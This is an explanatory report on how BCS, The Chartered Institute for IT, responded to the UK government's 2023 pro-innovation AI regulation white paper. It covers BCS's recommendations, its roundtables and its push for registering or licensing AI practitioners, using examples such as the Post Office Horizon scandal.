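# BCS's response to the UK's 2023 AI regulation white paper

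## The white paper and how BCS responded

In March 2023 the UK government published a white paper on regulating artificial intelligence (AI). Ministers use a white paper to set out policy before they decide whether to legislate. In this one, they proposed that existing regulators apply five common principles to AI, each in its own field. BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, supported the plan but argued that it would work only if the people who build and run AI systems met professional standards, appeared on a public register and answered for their conduct.

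BCS was asking for professional registration, which applies to individuals, whereas a new AI law or regulator would apply mainly to companies and their products. A professional body checks that a person is competent, the person accepts a code of conduct, and the body can strike them off for breaking it. Voluntary registration needs no Act of Parliament, but a rule that only registered people may do certain work (licensing) would normally need one.

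BCS, founded in 1957 as the British Computer Society, is the UK's professional body for computing. It is a registered charity with a Royal Charter and had roughly 70,000 members in 2023. It accredits university computing degrees and awards professional titles, including Chartered IT Professional (CITP), its standard for experienced practitioners. BCS therefore already ran much of the system it wanted the government to rely on, and it stood to gain members and influence if ministers agreed.

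### How the white paper was meant to work

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the UK government's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March 2023. The paper contains no legal definition of AI, but it describes two characteristics that make AI hard to regulate. AI systems are adaptive, meaning they infer patterns from data in ways that people often cannot follow, and some are autonomous, meaning they make decisions without anyone's express intent or continuing control. The government also chose to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. For example, it said that a chatbot handling customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis.

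The five principles build on an earlier set from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. In short form they are:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work securely and reliably throughout their life, and the people responsible should keep assessing and managing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI, and how the system reaches its decisions, in as much detail as the risk warrants.
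- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: organisations should oversee the supply and use of AI effectively, with clear lines of responsibility from design to retirement.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able to dispute an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

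Existing regulators would put these principles into practice. The government's press release of the same day, *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*, gave the Health and Safety Executive, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Competition and Markets Authority as examples, and promised practical guidance from regulators over the following 12 months. The government ruled out a new regulator for AI, arguing in the white paper that one would cause complexity and confusion and would probably conflict with the work of existing regulators.

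One of the white paper's case studies concerns an invented company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, which sells software that shortlists job applicants. The equality commission, the data protection regulator and the inspectorate for employment agencies could issue joint guidance for companies like it. The guidance might cover what information to provide, what checks to run on suppliers, how to detect and reduce bias, and how applicants could contest a result. The company could also follow published technical standards on transparency and bias. The example does not address the competence of whoever designed the shortlisting system, a gap that BCS wanted to fill.

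At first the principles would have no statutory force. The government expected to introduce a duty on regulators to "have due regard" to them when parliamentary time allowed. The duty would require regulators to show that they had taken the principles into account, but a regulator could still conclude that its sector needed no action. Ministers said they might drop the planned duty if monitoring showed that the voluntary version worked. They did not change liability rules, saying it was too soon to decide who in an AI supply chain should be responsible for what. The framework also created no new right to redress, so the fifth principle relied entirely on existing legal routes.

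Dividing the work among many regulators risks gaps and contradictions, and businesses had complained to the government about both. To address this, the white paper proposed a set of central functions, which the UK government would initially run itself. Officials would monitor whether the framework was working, keep a register of AI risks across the economy and watch for new developments. They would also help innovators navigate the rules, educate businesses and the public, and keep the UK's approach compatible with other countries' approaches.

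The help for innovators included a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which firms test products with regulators before or during release. The UK government set aside £2 million for it. The white paper proposed a pilot in a single sector with several regulators, offering tailored advice at first and possibly a test environment later.

Much of the practical detail would come from technical standards and AI assurance, which means checking and reporting whether an AI system is safe, trustworthy and working as intended. Assurance methods include impact assessments, audits, performance tests and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification). The UK government doubted that organisations could do all of this in-house and expected a market of outside assurance firms to grow. It also proposed three layers of standards. Regulators would first encourage general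 standards, such as those on risk management, then standards on particular issues such as bias, and finally standards for specific sectors.

The white paper's discussion of skills is mostly about the regulators' own staff. The government had found that many regulators lacked technical expertise in AI, knowledge of how one use of AI can fall under several sets of rules, or the capacity to share what they learned. It suggested a common pool of experts as one answer. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, also mentioned money for an AI talent network and hundreds of new PhDs, but this concerns the supply of specialists, not the standards they should meet. Neither the body of the white paper nor its annexes propose registration, certification or a competence standard for people who work on AI. The closest the white paper comes to an opening for BCS is the accountability principle,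 which covers "organisations or individuals" who design, train, operate or use AI. The government did not explain how an individual would demonstrate that accountability.

The consultation ran for 12 weeks, until 21 June 2023, and had 33 questions. None was specifically about the competence of practitioners, but respondents could raise it in answer to several, such as those on what the principles lacked and which non-regulatory tools would help most. According to the consultation's web page, the UK government's *AI regulation* (2023), officials received 409 written responses and engaged with 364 people through roundtables, workshops and meetings.

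### What BCS published, and when

BCS's response is spread over several documents, which do not all carry the same authority. The earliest concern a policy paper that preceded the white paper. The government published that paper, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*, on 18 July 2022, and it set out a first version of the scheme. BCS published a briefing on it that month and a formal written reply in September 2022. The reply identifies the policy paper as the document it is answering, but it is easily mistaken for an answer to the white paper because the two government titles are almost the same. The reply's file name also suggests a submission to a parliamentary select committee. BCS did submit evidence derived from the reply to the Commons Science and Technology Committee, on 25 November 2022 (BCS, 2022).

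Both texts are official BCS positions, and both predate the white paper by months. The government changed the scheme in between. It merged the principle of safety with security and robustness, and it replaced a small coordination layer with the fuller set of central functions. A criticism BCS made in 2022 may therefore concern something the white paper changed.

BCS's chief executive, Rashik Parmar, gave its first comment on the white paper itself on launch day, 29 March 2023. The UK government added his statement to its press release later that day, alongside quotations from DeepMind, Rolls-Royce, techUK and Microsoft. Parmar welcomed the flexible, cross-sector approach, the central monitoring of risk and the sandbox. He said that managing risk works best when the people who create AI work in "an accountable and professional culture, rooted in world-leading standards and qualifications".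 In a later review of the quarter, BCS described the statement as explaining how the approach could work "if supported by registered professionals", although Parmar had not mentioned a register. BCS also announced on launch day that it would work with its members to respond to the consultation by the June deadline.

Three weeks later, on 19 April, Adam Leon Smith of BCS gave introductory remarks at a parliamentary group's first discussion of the white paper. Policy Connect's *AI and Ethics* records that the meeting followed Chatham House rules, under which nobody may attribute what a speaker said. His appearance shows that BCS took part in the debate, but it is not evidence of BCS's position.

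In May 2023, the BCS Fellows Technical Advisory Group (F-TAG), chaired by Leon Smith, led the writing of a position paper called *Helping AI Grow Up Without Pressing Pause*. BCS's specialist groups on law, AI, software and the internet contributed. The paper states BCS's own view, but it was aimed at an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, which in March had called for a six-month halt to the development of advanced AI. It was not organised around the government's questions. In the same quarter, after the Competition and Markets Authority opened a review of the AI market, newspapers widely quoted Parmar as saying that IT professionals should have a licence to develop AI. This remark to the press went further than his launch-day statement.

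An open letter followed, calling on government and industry to see AI as "a transformational force for good, not an existential threat". BCS (2023) invited signatures from 7 June and had 1,374 by 14 July. The document with the signatures also includes a line on BCS's support for pro-innovation regulation. The letter is much stronger evidence of how many people shared BCS's optimism about AI than of what they thought about the white paper.

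The documents closest to a consultation response are the reports of two roundtables that BCS organised with the Office for AI, the government unit that worked on the white paper. The first roundtable was on what AI means for marginalised communities, and BCS published its report, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) regulation* (2023), in June. BCS ran the second, on safety and risk in engineering, with the National Engineering Policy Centre (NEPC), a partnership of 43 engineering bodies led by the Royal Academy of Engineering. In the report of that event, published in July, BCS describes it as the second of two it convened in response to the consultation.

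These reports largely record what invited experts said, and an expert's suggestion in a BCS discussion is not BCS policy. The experts' views are harder to separate from BCS's own in the July report, because BCS also refers there to its F-TAG paper and its call for professional standards.

The National Engineering Policy Centre (NEPC) then sent the government a written submission, *Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI)*, which answered many of the consultation's questions one by one. It draws on both roundtables and dates the one on safety and risk to 5 June 2023. It describes both as NEPC events led by BCS, whereas BCS presents the first as its own event with the Office for AI. The submission put the roundtable discussions into the consultation as formal written evidence, but the NEPC is its author, and it usually credits points from the roundtables to "contributors" or "participants"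 rather than to BCS.

### Whether BCS also sent a written answer

It is unclear from the public record whether BCS submitted its own answers to the 33 questions. Its list of policy papers includes the two roundtable reports for this consultation but no separate reply. The list also includes written responses to other 2023 inquiries, including one on generative AI in education and one on large language models, so BCS would probably have listed a formal reply to the white paper if it had submitted one. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a comparable body, published its reply as a separate document, *AI regulation*.

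In September 2023, however, the law firm Collyer Bristow (2023) named the British Computer Society among the organisations that had responded to the white paper, and added that "these responses have now been published". Its article discusses the replies of the Law Society and an accountancy body, with dates for both, but gives no date, link or detail for BCS. The firm may have meant the roundtable reports, or even the 2022 reply.

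The government published its reply to the consultation in February 2024 under the white paper's title, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. An annex names 207 respondents, and BCS is not among them. This does not rule out a submission from BCS, because the annex covers only people and organisations that used the online survey and leaves out the senders of the 150 emailed submissions that officials analysed. The NEPC and the Institution of Engineering and Technology are also missing from the annex, though both wrote replies. The government does acknowledge BCS's help in organising roundtables. The two roundtable reports remain the only published documents that BCS itself presents as a response to the consultation.

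## What BCS recommended

BCS accepted the government's plan and asked for additions to it. In his launch-day statement, which appears in BCS's *Pro innovation approach to AI regulation white paper welcomed by professional body*, Rashik Parmar said it was right to regulate the risk of using AI rather than the technology itself. He welcomed central monitoring and said the sandbox would "help break down barriers and remove obstacles". He did not comment directly on the use of existing regulators, which BCS had endorsed six months earlier.

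He added only one condition, an accountable professional culture among the people who create AI, but did not say how the government should bring this about. BCS's more specific requests are in its other documents.

### The requests of 2022

*Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), BCS's reply to the policy paper that preceded the white paper, contains the longest list of recommendations. BCS called a light-touch approach sensible for an emerging technology, but wanted regulators to be free to take more precautions with novel applications not yet tried in the real world.

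BCS also described "problematic" AI systems that it thought regulators should stop. These systems process streams of data in real time and use self-learning algorithms to inform decisions with serious consequences for people. It is hard to find out how the systems reach those decisions, challenges to the decisions cannot be settled definitively, and the decisions ultimately depend on judgement about the wider context. BCS expected these systems to fail regulatory approval unless their makers redesigned them. But the government had not proposed a general approval stage for AI, and outside fields such as medical devices, AI systems often did not need approval.

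BCS considered the government's draft principles appropriate but incomplete, and asked for six more. The table applies them to Good AI Recruitment, a fictional company in the white paper that sells software for shortlisting job applicants. The examples do not come from BCS.

| BCS's request | What the company might have to do | Closest of the five principles |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that keep a system sound and ethically used in foreseeable exceptional conditions | Test the software on a sudden flood of applications, and have staff ready to take over | Safety, security and robustness |
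| Evidence that the organisation explored and reduced foreseeable unintended consequences | Check whether the software marks down people with career breaks, and document any fix | Fairness; accountability and governance |
| Compliance with standards, so that digital audit tools work | Build the software to a published standard that auditors' tools support | Accountability and governance, though the white paper did not make standards compulsory |
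| Auditable data in a standard form that regulators can process digitally | Report test results in a common format | Transparency and explainability |
| Recording of outputs where necessary | Keep scores and shortlists so that investigators can look for bias | Contestability and redress |
| Governance that can handle software supply chains across several countries | Track suppliers' changes to components and retest after updates | Accountability and governance |

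The five principles mostly describe how AI systems, and the organisations behind them, should behave. Many of BCS's proposed additions would give regulators the evidence they need to check that behaviour. For example, if a rejected applicant alleges bias, the company needs a record of its software's output to confirm or refute the claim. BCS acknowledged that such records may contain personal data and so create a further data protection problem.

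The supply-chain request addresses the risk that a product will change after passing a check, even if the company selling it has not touched its own code. This can happen because most digital products combine components from suppliers in several countries, who often update, patch or replace them. The white paper's accountability principle covers the supply of AI as well as its use, but ministers had put off deciding who in the chain should be liable.

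Requiring every firm to comply with technical standards could favour the largest firms. The National Engineering Policy Centre (NEPC) supported technical standards but warned that established companies tend to set them, because the committees fill up with people who can afford to attend.

BCS asked the government to treat data quality as a separate issue, because an algorithm that performs well on clean test data may fail on real data with missing or inaccurate entries. It wanted checks and balances on any exemptions from AI rules, such as those data protection law gives to law enforcement and the intelligence services.

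BCS also asked how the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the communications regulator Ofcom would handle the extra work. AI systems change frequently, so a regulator might have to examine the same product repeatedly. BCS asked what would happen when several regulators covered one system but interpreted a principle such as fairness differently. A firm could then satisfy one regulator but not another. The white paper addressed these concerns in outline by proposing central functions and suggesting a shared pool of experts.

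BCS wanted the government to phase in new rules carefully, because it expected many schools, NHS trusts, farms, and construction and logistics firms to struggle at first. It pointed to the introduction of the General Data Protection Regulation, when many smaller organisations decided the simplest way to comply was to avoid keeping data, and so lost the chance to use it lawfully. A similar reaction to AI rules would lead firms to abandon useful systems because they could not work out how to comply.

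BCS's main argument was that regulation should leave organisations as free as possible to innovate, provided they can show that they are ethical, competent and accountable. BCS suggested that regulators work with professional bodies on codes of practice, and cited the government's proposed voluntary code for app developers as a precedent.

BCS still wanted more principles after the white paper came out. Nyamande, a BCS policy manager, told a House of Lords committee on BCS's behalf in September 2023 that the principles "should be extended further" (*Capabilities and Trends of Large Language Models*, 2023). Nyamande gave two of the 2022 requests as examples, on exceptional conditions and unintended consequences, but did not discuss how far the revised principles already covered them.

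### Continuing AI development without a pause

In BCS's *Helping AI grow up without pressing 'pause'*, F-TAG opposed the Future of Life Institute's proposed six-month pause. Its main argument was that some companies, criminals and countries would carry on and gain an advantage over everyone who stopped. In Business Biscuit's *An AI 'pause' will hand advantage to bad actors, warns BCS*, Parmar said nobody could be certain of compliance "when the rewards for breaking an embargo are so rich".

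F-TAG also argued, less convincingly, that a pause would delay work on problems such as climate change and disease. The institute had asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, but F-TAG in places treated the proposal as a pause on all AI research. F-TAG itself said that most of the AI work having an impact was narrow in application, so a halt to training the most powerful general models would have left much of it unaffected.

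F-TAG thought development should continue on these conditions:

- Organisations are open about how they develop and use AI, comply with the law and let independent third parties audit their processes and systems.
- People see clear warnings and labels, and can give informed consent before an organisation subjects them to an AI product or service.
- Competent, ethical and inclusive IT professionals develop AI, with the support of professional registration.
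- Government and industry expand computing education and adult digital skills programmes, so that the public can understand AI.
- Developers test AI robustly in regulatory sandboxes.

The kind of independent audit F-TAG wanted was not yet available for AI. For many other products in the UK, auditors check them against a published standard, and the UK Accreditation Service accredits the auditors. AI had no accredited certification schemes or auditors, and F-TAG expected the necessary international standards to take at least another 12 to 18 months. Many companies already sold services resembling audits, but F-TAG complained that they were "no more regulated than AI development itself".

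F-TAG suggested using sandboxes to test what skills and registration AI assurance professionals should need, but did not describe how such a trial would work. One possibility would be to give several assessors the same AI system, with known faults, and see whether those with particular qualifications found more of the faults. A trial like this could show whether a registration requirement improved the quality of audits.

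The NEPC supported telling people about AI in some cases, but noted that a label shows only that AI is present, not how it might fail. It doubted that someone using a self-driving car would benefit from knowing that AI helped the car perceive the road. Consent also means little when people would lose a lot by refusing. A job applicant who objects to Good AI Recruitment's software, for example, might have to give up on the job.

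BCS made a shorter case in its open letter of June 2023, which appears in BCS's *The future of AI*. It denied outright that AI is an existential threat but gave no argument for this. It said AI's benefits depend on getting "critical decisions about its development and use right", and called for professional and technical standards in AI roles, a robust code of conduct, international collaboration and "fully resourced regulation". According to BCS (2023), Parmar told the press that month that fears of AI came partly from films such as *The Terminator*, but also that regulation was key to winning public trust.

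### The premise about reasoning

F-TAG's case also rested on its view that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, were not a significant advance in reasoning ability. It argued that they only seemed to reason better because people tend to see human qualities in machines, and called them "a distraction" from the task of improving AI's reasoning. It described the suggestion that "too powerful" AI would emerge within six years as "somewhat misleading". Nyamande repeated the claim about reasoning in September 2023 and predicted mostly incremental change over the next three years.

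Later results contradict F-TAG's view of language models. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a language model trained to work through a problem in steps before it answers. That December, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-1 test of reasoning with unfamiliar visual puzzles, reported that an early version of o1's successor, o3, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. The earlier GPT-4o had scored about 5%. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. F-TAG's six-year period runs until 2029, but one of its reasons for doubt, that useful AI was mostly narrow, is out of date.

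Several of BCS's recommendations still hold despite this mistake. The argument that some countries and companies would ignore a pause does not depend on how well language models reason. Neither does the case for audits, registration or public education, which more capable models probably strengthen. But F-TAG's suggestion that a pause would delay vital research because of worries about mere text generation does depend on how well the models reason. Nyamande's conclusion that it was too early to say whether language models needed their own regulatory approach also depends on this in part.

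F-TAG's view that the missing safeguards were a matter of governance, not technical innovation, also looks weaker if models are powerful. It was already hard to reconcile with F-TAG's statement in the same paper that preventing unsafe answers from chatbots would require significant technical advances.

### Fairness, redress and co-design

At the first of the two roundtables, in June 2023, 14 participants discussed what the white paper's principles would mean for marginalised groups. BCS reported that they all thought AI could improve these groups' lives, but only with government leadership, trusted industry partners and properly funded, long-term engagement.

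Several speakers focused on data when discussing fairness. Elsa Zekeng, founder of the BCS specialist group Embrace, described a skin cancer test that failed on Black and ethnic minority skin because its developers had used too little data from those groups. Mark Martin, co-founder of UKBlack Tech, warned that fully anonymising data could harm inclusion and representation. An auditor cannot compare results between groups if the data no longer shows who belongs to each group.

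Adam Leon Smith, the chair of F-TAG, said that making a model work well for many groups would reduce its accuracy for the "so-called average person". He expected no technical solution for about five years. The white paper's fairness principle does not specify how much accuracy a firm should give up for some people to serve others better.

The speakers also differed on how far to rely on professionals. Jack Painter of WISE, which promotes women in science and engineering, thought AI could make recruitment more objective if its developers were professionally certified and trained in diversity. Tristi Tanaka, a healthcare technology expert and member of two BCS specialist groups, said that experts' goodwill was too weak to counter the drive to profit from AI. This is a problem for BCS's main recommendation, because a code of conduct for practitioners does not change what their employers want.

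On redress, Kavita Kapoor, who chairs BCS's Pride group, said people should be able to "push back and challenge" systems that affect them badly. To do that, they need to know what is happening. Anne-Marie Imafidon, chief executive of the charity Stemettes, cited a finding that 52% of retail and logistics workers did not understand why their employers collected their data.

Kapoor and Marc Goblot, the founder of Tech For Disability, also wanted marginalised people to help design AI. Goblot said technology often fails to meet disabled people's specific needs, and that involving them would require funding and infrastructure. None of the five principles requires firms to involve the people their systems affect. The NEPC endorsed this kind of co-design in its submission but said it would probably not work everywhere, for example in self-driving vehicles.

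### Human oversight, safety cases and certification

The second roundtable for the UK government's Office for AI was about safety. Austin Tate of the University of Edinburgh worried about people deploying autonomous systems without human oversight. He wanted the government to consider how to keep humans in command before it left the matter to individual regulators. Chris Elliott, a systems engineer at Engineering X, agreed and gave examples from medicine. Leon Smith said that nobody should rely on AI in a safety-critical setting unless it made the whole system safer.

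The two organisers' accounts disagree on whether the roundtable discussed human oversight. BCS listed deployment without human oversight as the first key point, whereas the NEPC wrote that the roundtable had not addressed human control. BCS attributed specific remarks to named speakers, so oversight almost certainly came up. The NEPC may have meant something narrower, such as a doctor's ability to reject an AI system's advice or ask for an explanation first.

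Safety cases appear only in the NEPC's submission. A safety case is a document showing the hazards of using AI in a particular setting, how serious the risks are and what the developer is doing about them. According to the NEPC, contributors said publishing these documents would help the public, developers and users. But companies might withhold detail to protect their intellectual property, so one contributor suggested that public bodies take the lead.

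Elliott wanted the AI industry to learn from failure as aviation does, by looking for causes instead of someone to blame. He recommended an equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, whose main purpose would be to prevent the next accident. BCS had made a similar request in 2022, when it asked for outputs to be recorded, but it had emphasised challenges to individual decisions. Ibrahim Habli of the University of York also praised aviation's safety culture. He said more principles were not needed and asked for practical guidance from professional bodies, although BCS had asked for six more principles the year before.

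Views on certification were also mixed. Carolyn Ten Holter of the University of Oxford said that certifying engineers and developers would help the industry improve. The NEPC reported that contributors also supported accreditation for the development and use of AI, partly because new tools were making it easier for less skilled people to build systems. Habli cautioned that certified people are not always competent. In its key points, BCS said that certification would build public trust but left out Habli's caution.

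### Flexibility and alignment with the EU

BCS's demands have become firmer over time. In 2022 it asked the government to consider how regulation could encourage good professional practice, and in 2023 F-TAG wanted registration to support the people developing AI. BCS now asks the government to require AI practitioners to register, ideally at chartered level.

BCS has been less consistent on EU regulation. In 2021, BCS warned that strict EU rules would affect British firms selling AI services in the EU and that UK professional standards would have to rise quickly, according to National Technology News' *EU AI regulations will force UK to scale up quickly, warns BCS*. In 2022, BCS asked for minimal divergence from the EU so that UK companies could compete more easily in European markets. Six months later, Parmar welcomed UK regulation that would be "more flexible" than the EU's. BCS now wants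 the UK to align its AI governance with international frameworks, including the EU AI Act.

These positions are partly compatible. In BCS's July 2022 briefing, Leon Smith said that the UK principles implied a similar technical direction to the EU AI Act, despite significant differences in implementation. The UK could therefore use similar technical standards but leave enforcement to its existing regulators. Parmar, who praised flexibility, also supported aligning approaches between international partners.

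Flexibility and alignment help different firms. A British company that sells recruitment software in the EU must meet EU rules whatever the UK decides, so looser UK rules save it little, and different ones could add to its costs. A company that sells only in the UK gains from flexibility and would bear the cost of alignment. BCS's recommendations do not address this trade-off.

The conflict remained in January 2026, when *BCS' response to the AI Growth Lab consultation* (Penketh, 2026) set out BCS's views on a proposed economy-wide sandbox. Penketh, a BCS policy manager, argues that aligning the sandbox with the EU AI Act would keep UK products competitive internationally. The response recommends following the EU's definitions of high-risk systems when choosing which uses of AI to prioritise, but in the same answer it advises against "importing external risk taxonomies wholesale". Penketh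 compiled the response from the views of four BCS Fellows, which may explain the mixed advice.

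## How registering AI practitioners would work, and the case for and against

BCS wants individual AI practitioners to be accountable for their work, whether or not the UK follows EU rules on AI products. It already has a public register and a code of conduct, but it has been less clear about who would have to join the register and what would happen to people who did not.

### Who would have to register

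*Living with AI and emerging technologies*, a 2024 paper by a BCS specialist group, called for registering every technologist in "a high-stakes IT role, in particular AI", but did not define high stakes. BCS's election manifesto that June proposed registering anyone with a significant role in IT, including leaders who use technology in health, defence and other public services, according to Say's (2024) *BCS advocates that unethical tech leaders should be 'struck off'*.

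BCS's *Trustworthy Technology* (2025) defines a role as high-impact if it involves automated decisions about who gets essential services, work with sensitive data such as medical records, or designing, buying or running critical infrastructure. But BCS also wanted registration to be a condition of all public sector technology roles, and said that for contractors it should apply "first and foremost" to lead and senior staff. It is therefore unclear whether a junior web developer at a local council would have to register.

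The definition is also hard to apply to private companies. Good AI Recruitment, a fictional company in the white paper, influences who gets a job interview, which is not obviously an essential service. Its engineers might still qualify because applicants disclose their disabilities or ethnicity, information that data protection law treats as sensitive. But BCS aimed its 2025 recommendations at the public sector, so they would affect the company only if it sold its software to a public body.

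### How BCS assesses competence

Applicants for CITP must belong to BCS or to another body licensed to award the title. BCS's *CITP standard* uses the Skills Framework for the Information Age, a catalogue of IT skills with seven levels of responsibility. Applicants need at least four skills in their own area, two of them at level 5 and two at level 3 or above. They also need level 3 knowledge of five skills outside that area. Certain qualifications count towards these requirements.

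Applicants then describe how they have led work, made decisions and solved problems. These examples must also cover ethics, which has no separate test. Across them, applicants must deal at least once with sustainability, with equality and diversity, and with legal, social or professional issues.

The process is mostly a review of the applicant's own account. According to BCS's *Chartered IT Professional (CITP)*, applicants submit written statements and a CV, and name a supporter who knows their work, such as a colleague, client or employer. A trained volunteer who already holds CITP assesses the application, and a panel reviews the volunteer's recommendation. The application costs £160 and registration £46 a year, on top of membership. After five years, registrants must submit evidence that they are still competent.

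Other bodies that award CITP may have had to do more than BCS itself. BCS's undated *Guidance for assessors* requires them to have two assessors who agree, and normally to hold an interview. BCS's description of its own process mentions neither requirement.

BCS says on its web page for AI practitioners that CITP "now recognises AI expertise". An AI apprenticeship counts towards part of the standard, though in *Opportunity to achieve CITP* BCS asks graduates of the apprenticeship for further evidence of how much responsibility they have held. However, none of the standard's six specialisms is AI, and the closest is data and analytics. Someone could therefore become chartered for work on cyber security and go on to lead an AI project. A customer who wanted to know whether that person could test software for bias would have to check the person's skills as well as the title.

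CITP is also meant for people with influence and responsibility, so many junior staff could not get it, though BCS has another register, RITTech, for technicians. BCS's CITP page does not give the number of registrants, so it is hard to judge how far BCS is from covering even the public sector.

### What registrants promise, and what removal costs them

Every member signs the BCS code of conduct. Much of the code is general, such as the duty to have due regard for privacy, security and public health, but some duties would matter a great deal in AI. Members may take on only work within their competence, and they answer for the work of people they supervise. They must not misrepresent or withhold information about how a product performs, unless they are legally bound to keep it confidential. An engineer who knew that Good AI Recruitment's software marked down people with career breaks would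 break the code by telling customers that it treated everyone equally.

The code is less helpful to an engineer whose employer wants to keep the fault quiet. Members may disclose confidential information only if legislation requires it or the "relevant authority", normally their employer or client, gives permission. UK whistleblowing law protects some disclosures but does not generally require them. On a literal reading, an engineer who reports the fault could be legally protected against dismissal and still break the code. BCS said in its 2024 paper that professional bodies should support whistleblowing, but did not propose changing this rule.

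BCS invites reports of breaches of its code of conduct and can remove members, though its code of conduct page has no figures on complaints or removals. Removed members lose the title Chartered IT Professional (CITP), because the *Chartered IT Professional standard* of the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) lets people use the letters CITP only while they belong to a licensed body, such as the IET. They can still work, as Alastair Revell, BCS's president in 2024, acknowledged in remarks reported by Say: "we can't stop people from practising, because we don't regulate them".

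### From voluntary registration to a licence

The effect of removal from the register would depend on who requires registration. If it is voluntary, the person would lose some standing. If an employer or customer requires it, the person would lose access to those jobs and contracts but could work elsewhere. Under licensing, where the law requires registration, nobody could lawfully give them the restricted work. BCS has supported each of these three arrangements at some point.

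| When and where | What BCS wanted | How binding it would be |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022, BCS's reply to the policy paper | Regulators encourage good professional practice; in an example, a company helps its staff to register | Voluntary |
| May 2023, F-TAG's paper | Registration supports the professionals who develop AI | Not specified |
| Spring 2023, Rashik Parmar's remarks to the press | IT professionals have a licence to develop AI | Apparently a legal requirement |
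| 2024, BCS's *Living with AI* | Practitioners are "licenced professionals"; employers consider professional status when hiring and promoting | Unclear |
| June 2024, manifesto and Revell's comments in Say | People in significant IT roles register; Revell wants chartered status to be a licence in key areas such as AI | A legal requirement in those areas |
| September 2025, BCS's *Trustworthy Technology* | Registration is a condition of public sector technology jobs and contracts | A requirement set by the government as employer and customer |

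The 2024 paper uses the word "licenced", but it asks the government to legislate for standards and certification and to strengthen professional accreditation, not to bar unregistered people from any work. Parmar went further when the paper came out. According to UKAuthority, he said, "We have a register of doctors who can be struck off", and asked why AI professionals should not be licensed too.

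The 2025 proposal is easier to put into practice than a licence because ministers could require registration in job descriptions and tenders, probably without an Act of Parliament. BCS pointed to a precedent in the civil service, where the Government Economic Service sets a common benchmark for economists' roles.

### The logistics company

In its 2022 reply, BCS gave an example of how AI governance can fail. A national logistics company's HR department uses a new AI system to make decisions about staff performance. The company tells its IT department, which is short of staff and money, to make sure the system complies with AI regulations.

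The IT department has no data scientists to check the system and lacks the relationships with managers it would need to change how they use it. It has no direct line to the board because the finance office funds it. The finance director is also the data protection officer but does not oversee how HR uses AI, so cannot assure the board that the company complies, and the company fails.

Registration would fix little of this. It could help the company find someone with the right skills, if the register showed who had AI experience. The code would also give the head of IT a reason to refuse the job, since members may not take on work beyond their competence. A refusal might have alerted the board before the regulator did. But only the company's leaders could provide the money and staff, give IT authority over HR's use of the system, and create a route to the board.

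In BCS's solution, the company appoints a chief technology officer who reports to the board and takes over both data protection and the oversight of AI. The company then helps its HR and IT teams register with professional bodies. BCS did not mention that data protection law forbids giving a data protection officer other duties that create a conflict of interest. A chief technology officer in this post would often be checking their own decisions.

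The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, instead proposed in its reply to the white paper that organisations appoint an AI officer, so that accountability would sit within the organisation. In the logistics company, this would deal directly with the main failure, that nobody with authority is in charge of the AI system. But an AI officer might not be competent, and the company could dismiss one who caused trouble. Registration and the AI officer role work well together, because a registered officer would have both a position in the company and a duty to an outside body.

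### The Post Office Horizon scandal

BCS's main example of why registration matters is the Post Office Horizon scandal. Between 2000 and 2015, the Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches over shortfalls recorded by Horizon, a faulty accounting system from Fujitsu. It also sued some of them. BCS's *Learning from the Post Office Horizon IT scandal* describes how the Post Office falsely accused Lee Castleton of stealing £25,000, and how he went bankrupt after losing in court. Revell said that the scandal showed computing could no longer be "a wild west profession", although he stressed that many other professions were involved.

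Registration already existed in the Horizon case, however. Engprax's *Horizon IT Scandal British Computer Society role in scandal exposed* (2024) reports that Gareth Jenkins, a former Fujitsu employee who gave expert evidence for the Post Office, told a court that he was a Chartered Engineer and a Chartered IT Professional. Engprax, a software audit firm that has campaigned against BCS's handling of the affair, argued that such titles can influence juries. In its polling, the public was more likely to trust chartered engineers than any of 15 other types of software engineer.

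In January 2024, BCS pledged to take any appropriate action under its code once the Horizon cases had concluded. Engprax doubted the pledge because it believed Jenkins's membership had lapsed and BCS might not be able to discipline a former member. In November 2024, Engprax reported that Jenkins had resigned his credentials after being warned that he could face disciplinary action. This suggests that he had still been a member and that BCS had not waited for the public inquiry to finish, since Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* still listed the inquiry's second report among the events to come.

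If the case ended when Jenkins resigned, nobody ruled on whether he had broken the code. Professional bodies can prevent this by continuing a case after the member has left, as the IET's *Disciplinary Regulations* (2024) allow.

The Post Office's lawyers offer a better test of licensing, because solicitors and barristers need permission to practise. Charges against two solicitors at the profession's disciplinary tribunal were not reported until June 2026 (Harris-Davison, 2026, *Two solicitors linked to Post Office scandal charged with misconduct*). In October, *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers* (Rose, 2026) reported that the board advising on compensation was worried about regulators' ability to investigate the lawyers. The tribunal can end a solicitor's career, which BCS cannot do to a programmer, but that threat did not prevent the Post Office prosecutions.

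Junade Ali, Engprax's chief executive, made a similar argument in *How we risk learning the wrong lessons from the Horizon IT scandal* (HackerNoon, 2024). He thought the call to license AI practitioners was an opportunistic use of the scandal. Law and finance were already heavily regulated, and in his view organisations lacked a culture of listening to insiders who raised concerns. He wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers, but accepted that some form of regulation might help.

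BCS agrees with him about whistleblowing, but they disagree about what a licence would add. A licence could make it more effective for an engineer to refuse to release an unsafe system. At present, the company can replace that engineer with someone who has signed no code of conduct. If the law required both to be registered, the replacement would risk their career by agreeing to the release. This works only if the regulator enforces the code and colleagues are willing to report breaches, and the Horizon case gives reasons to doubt both.

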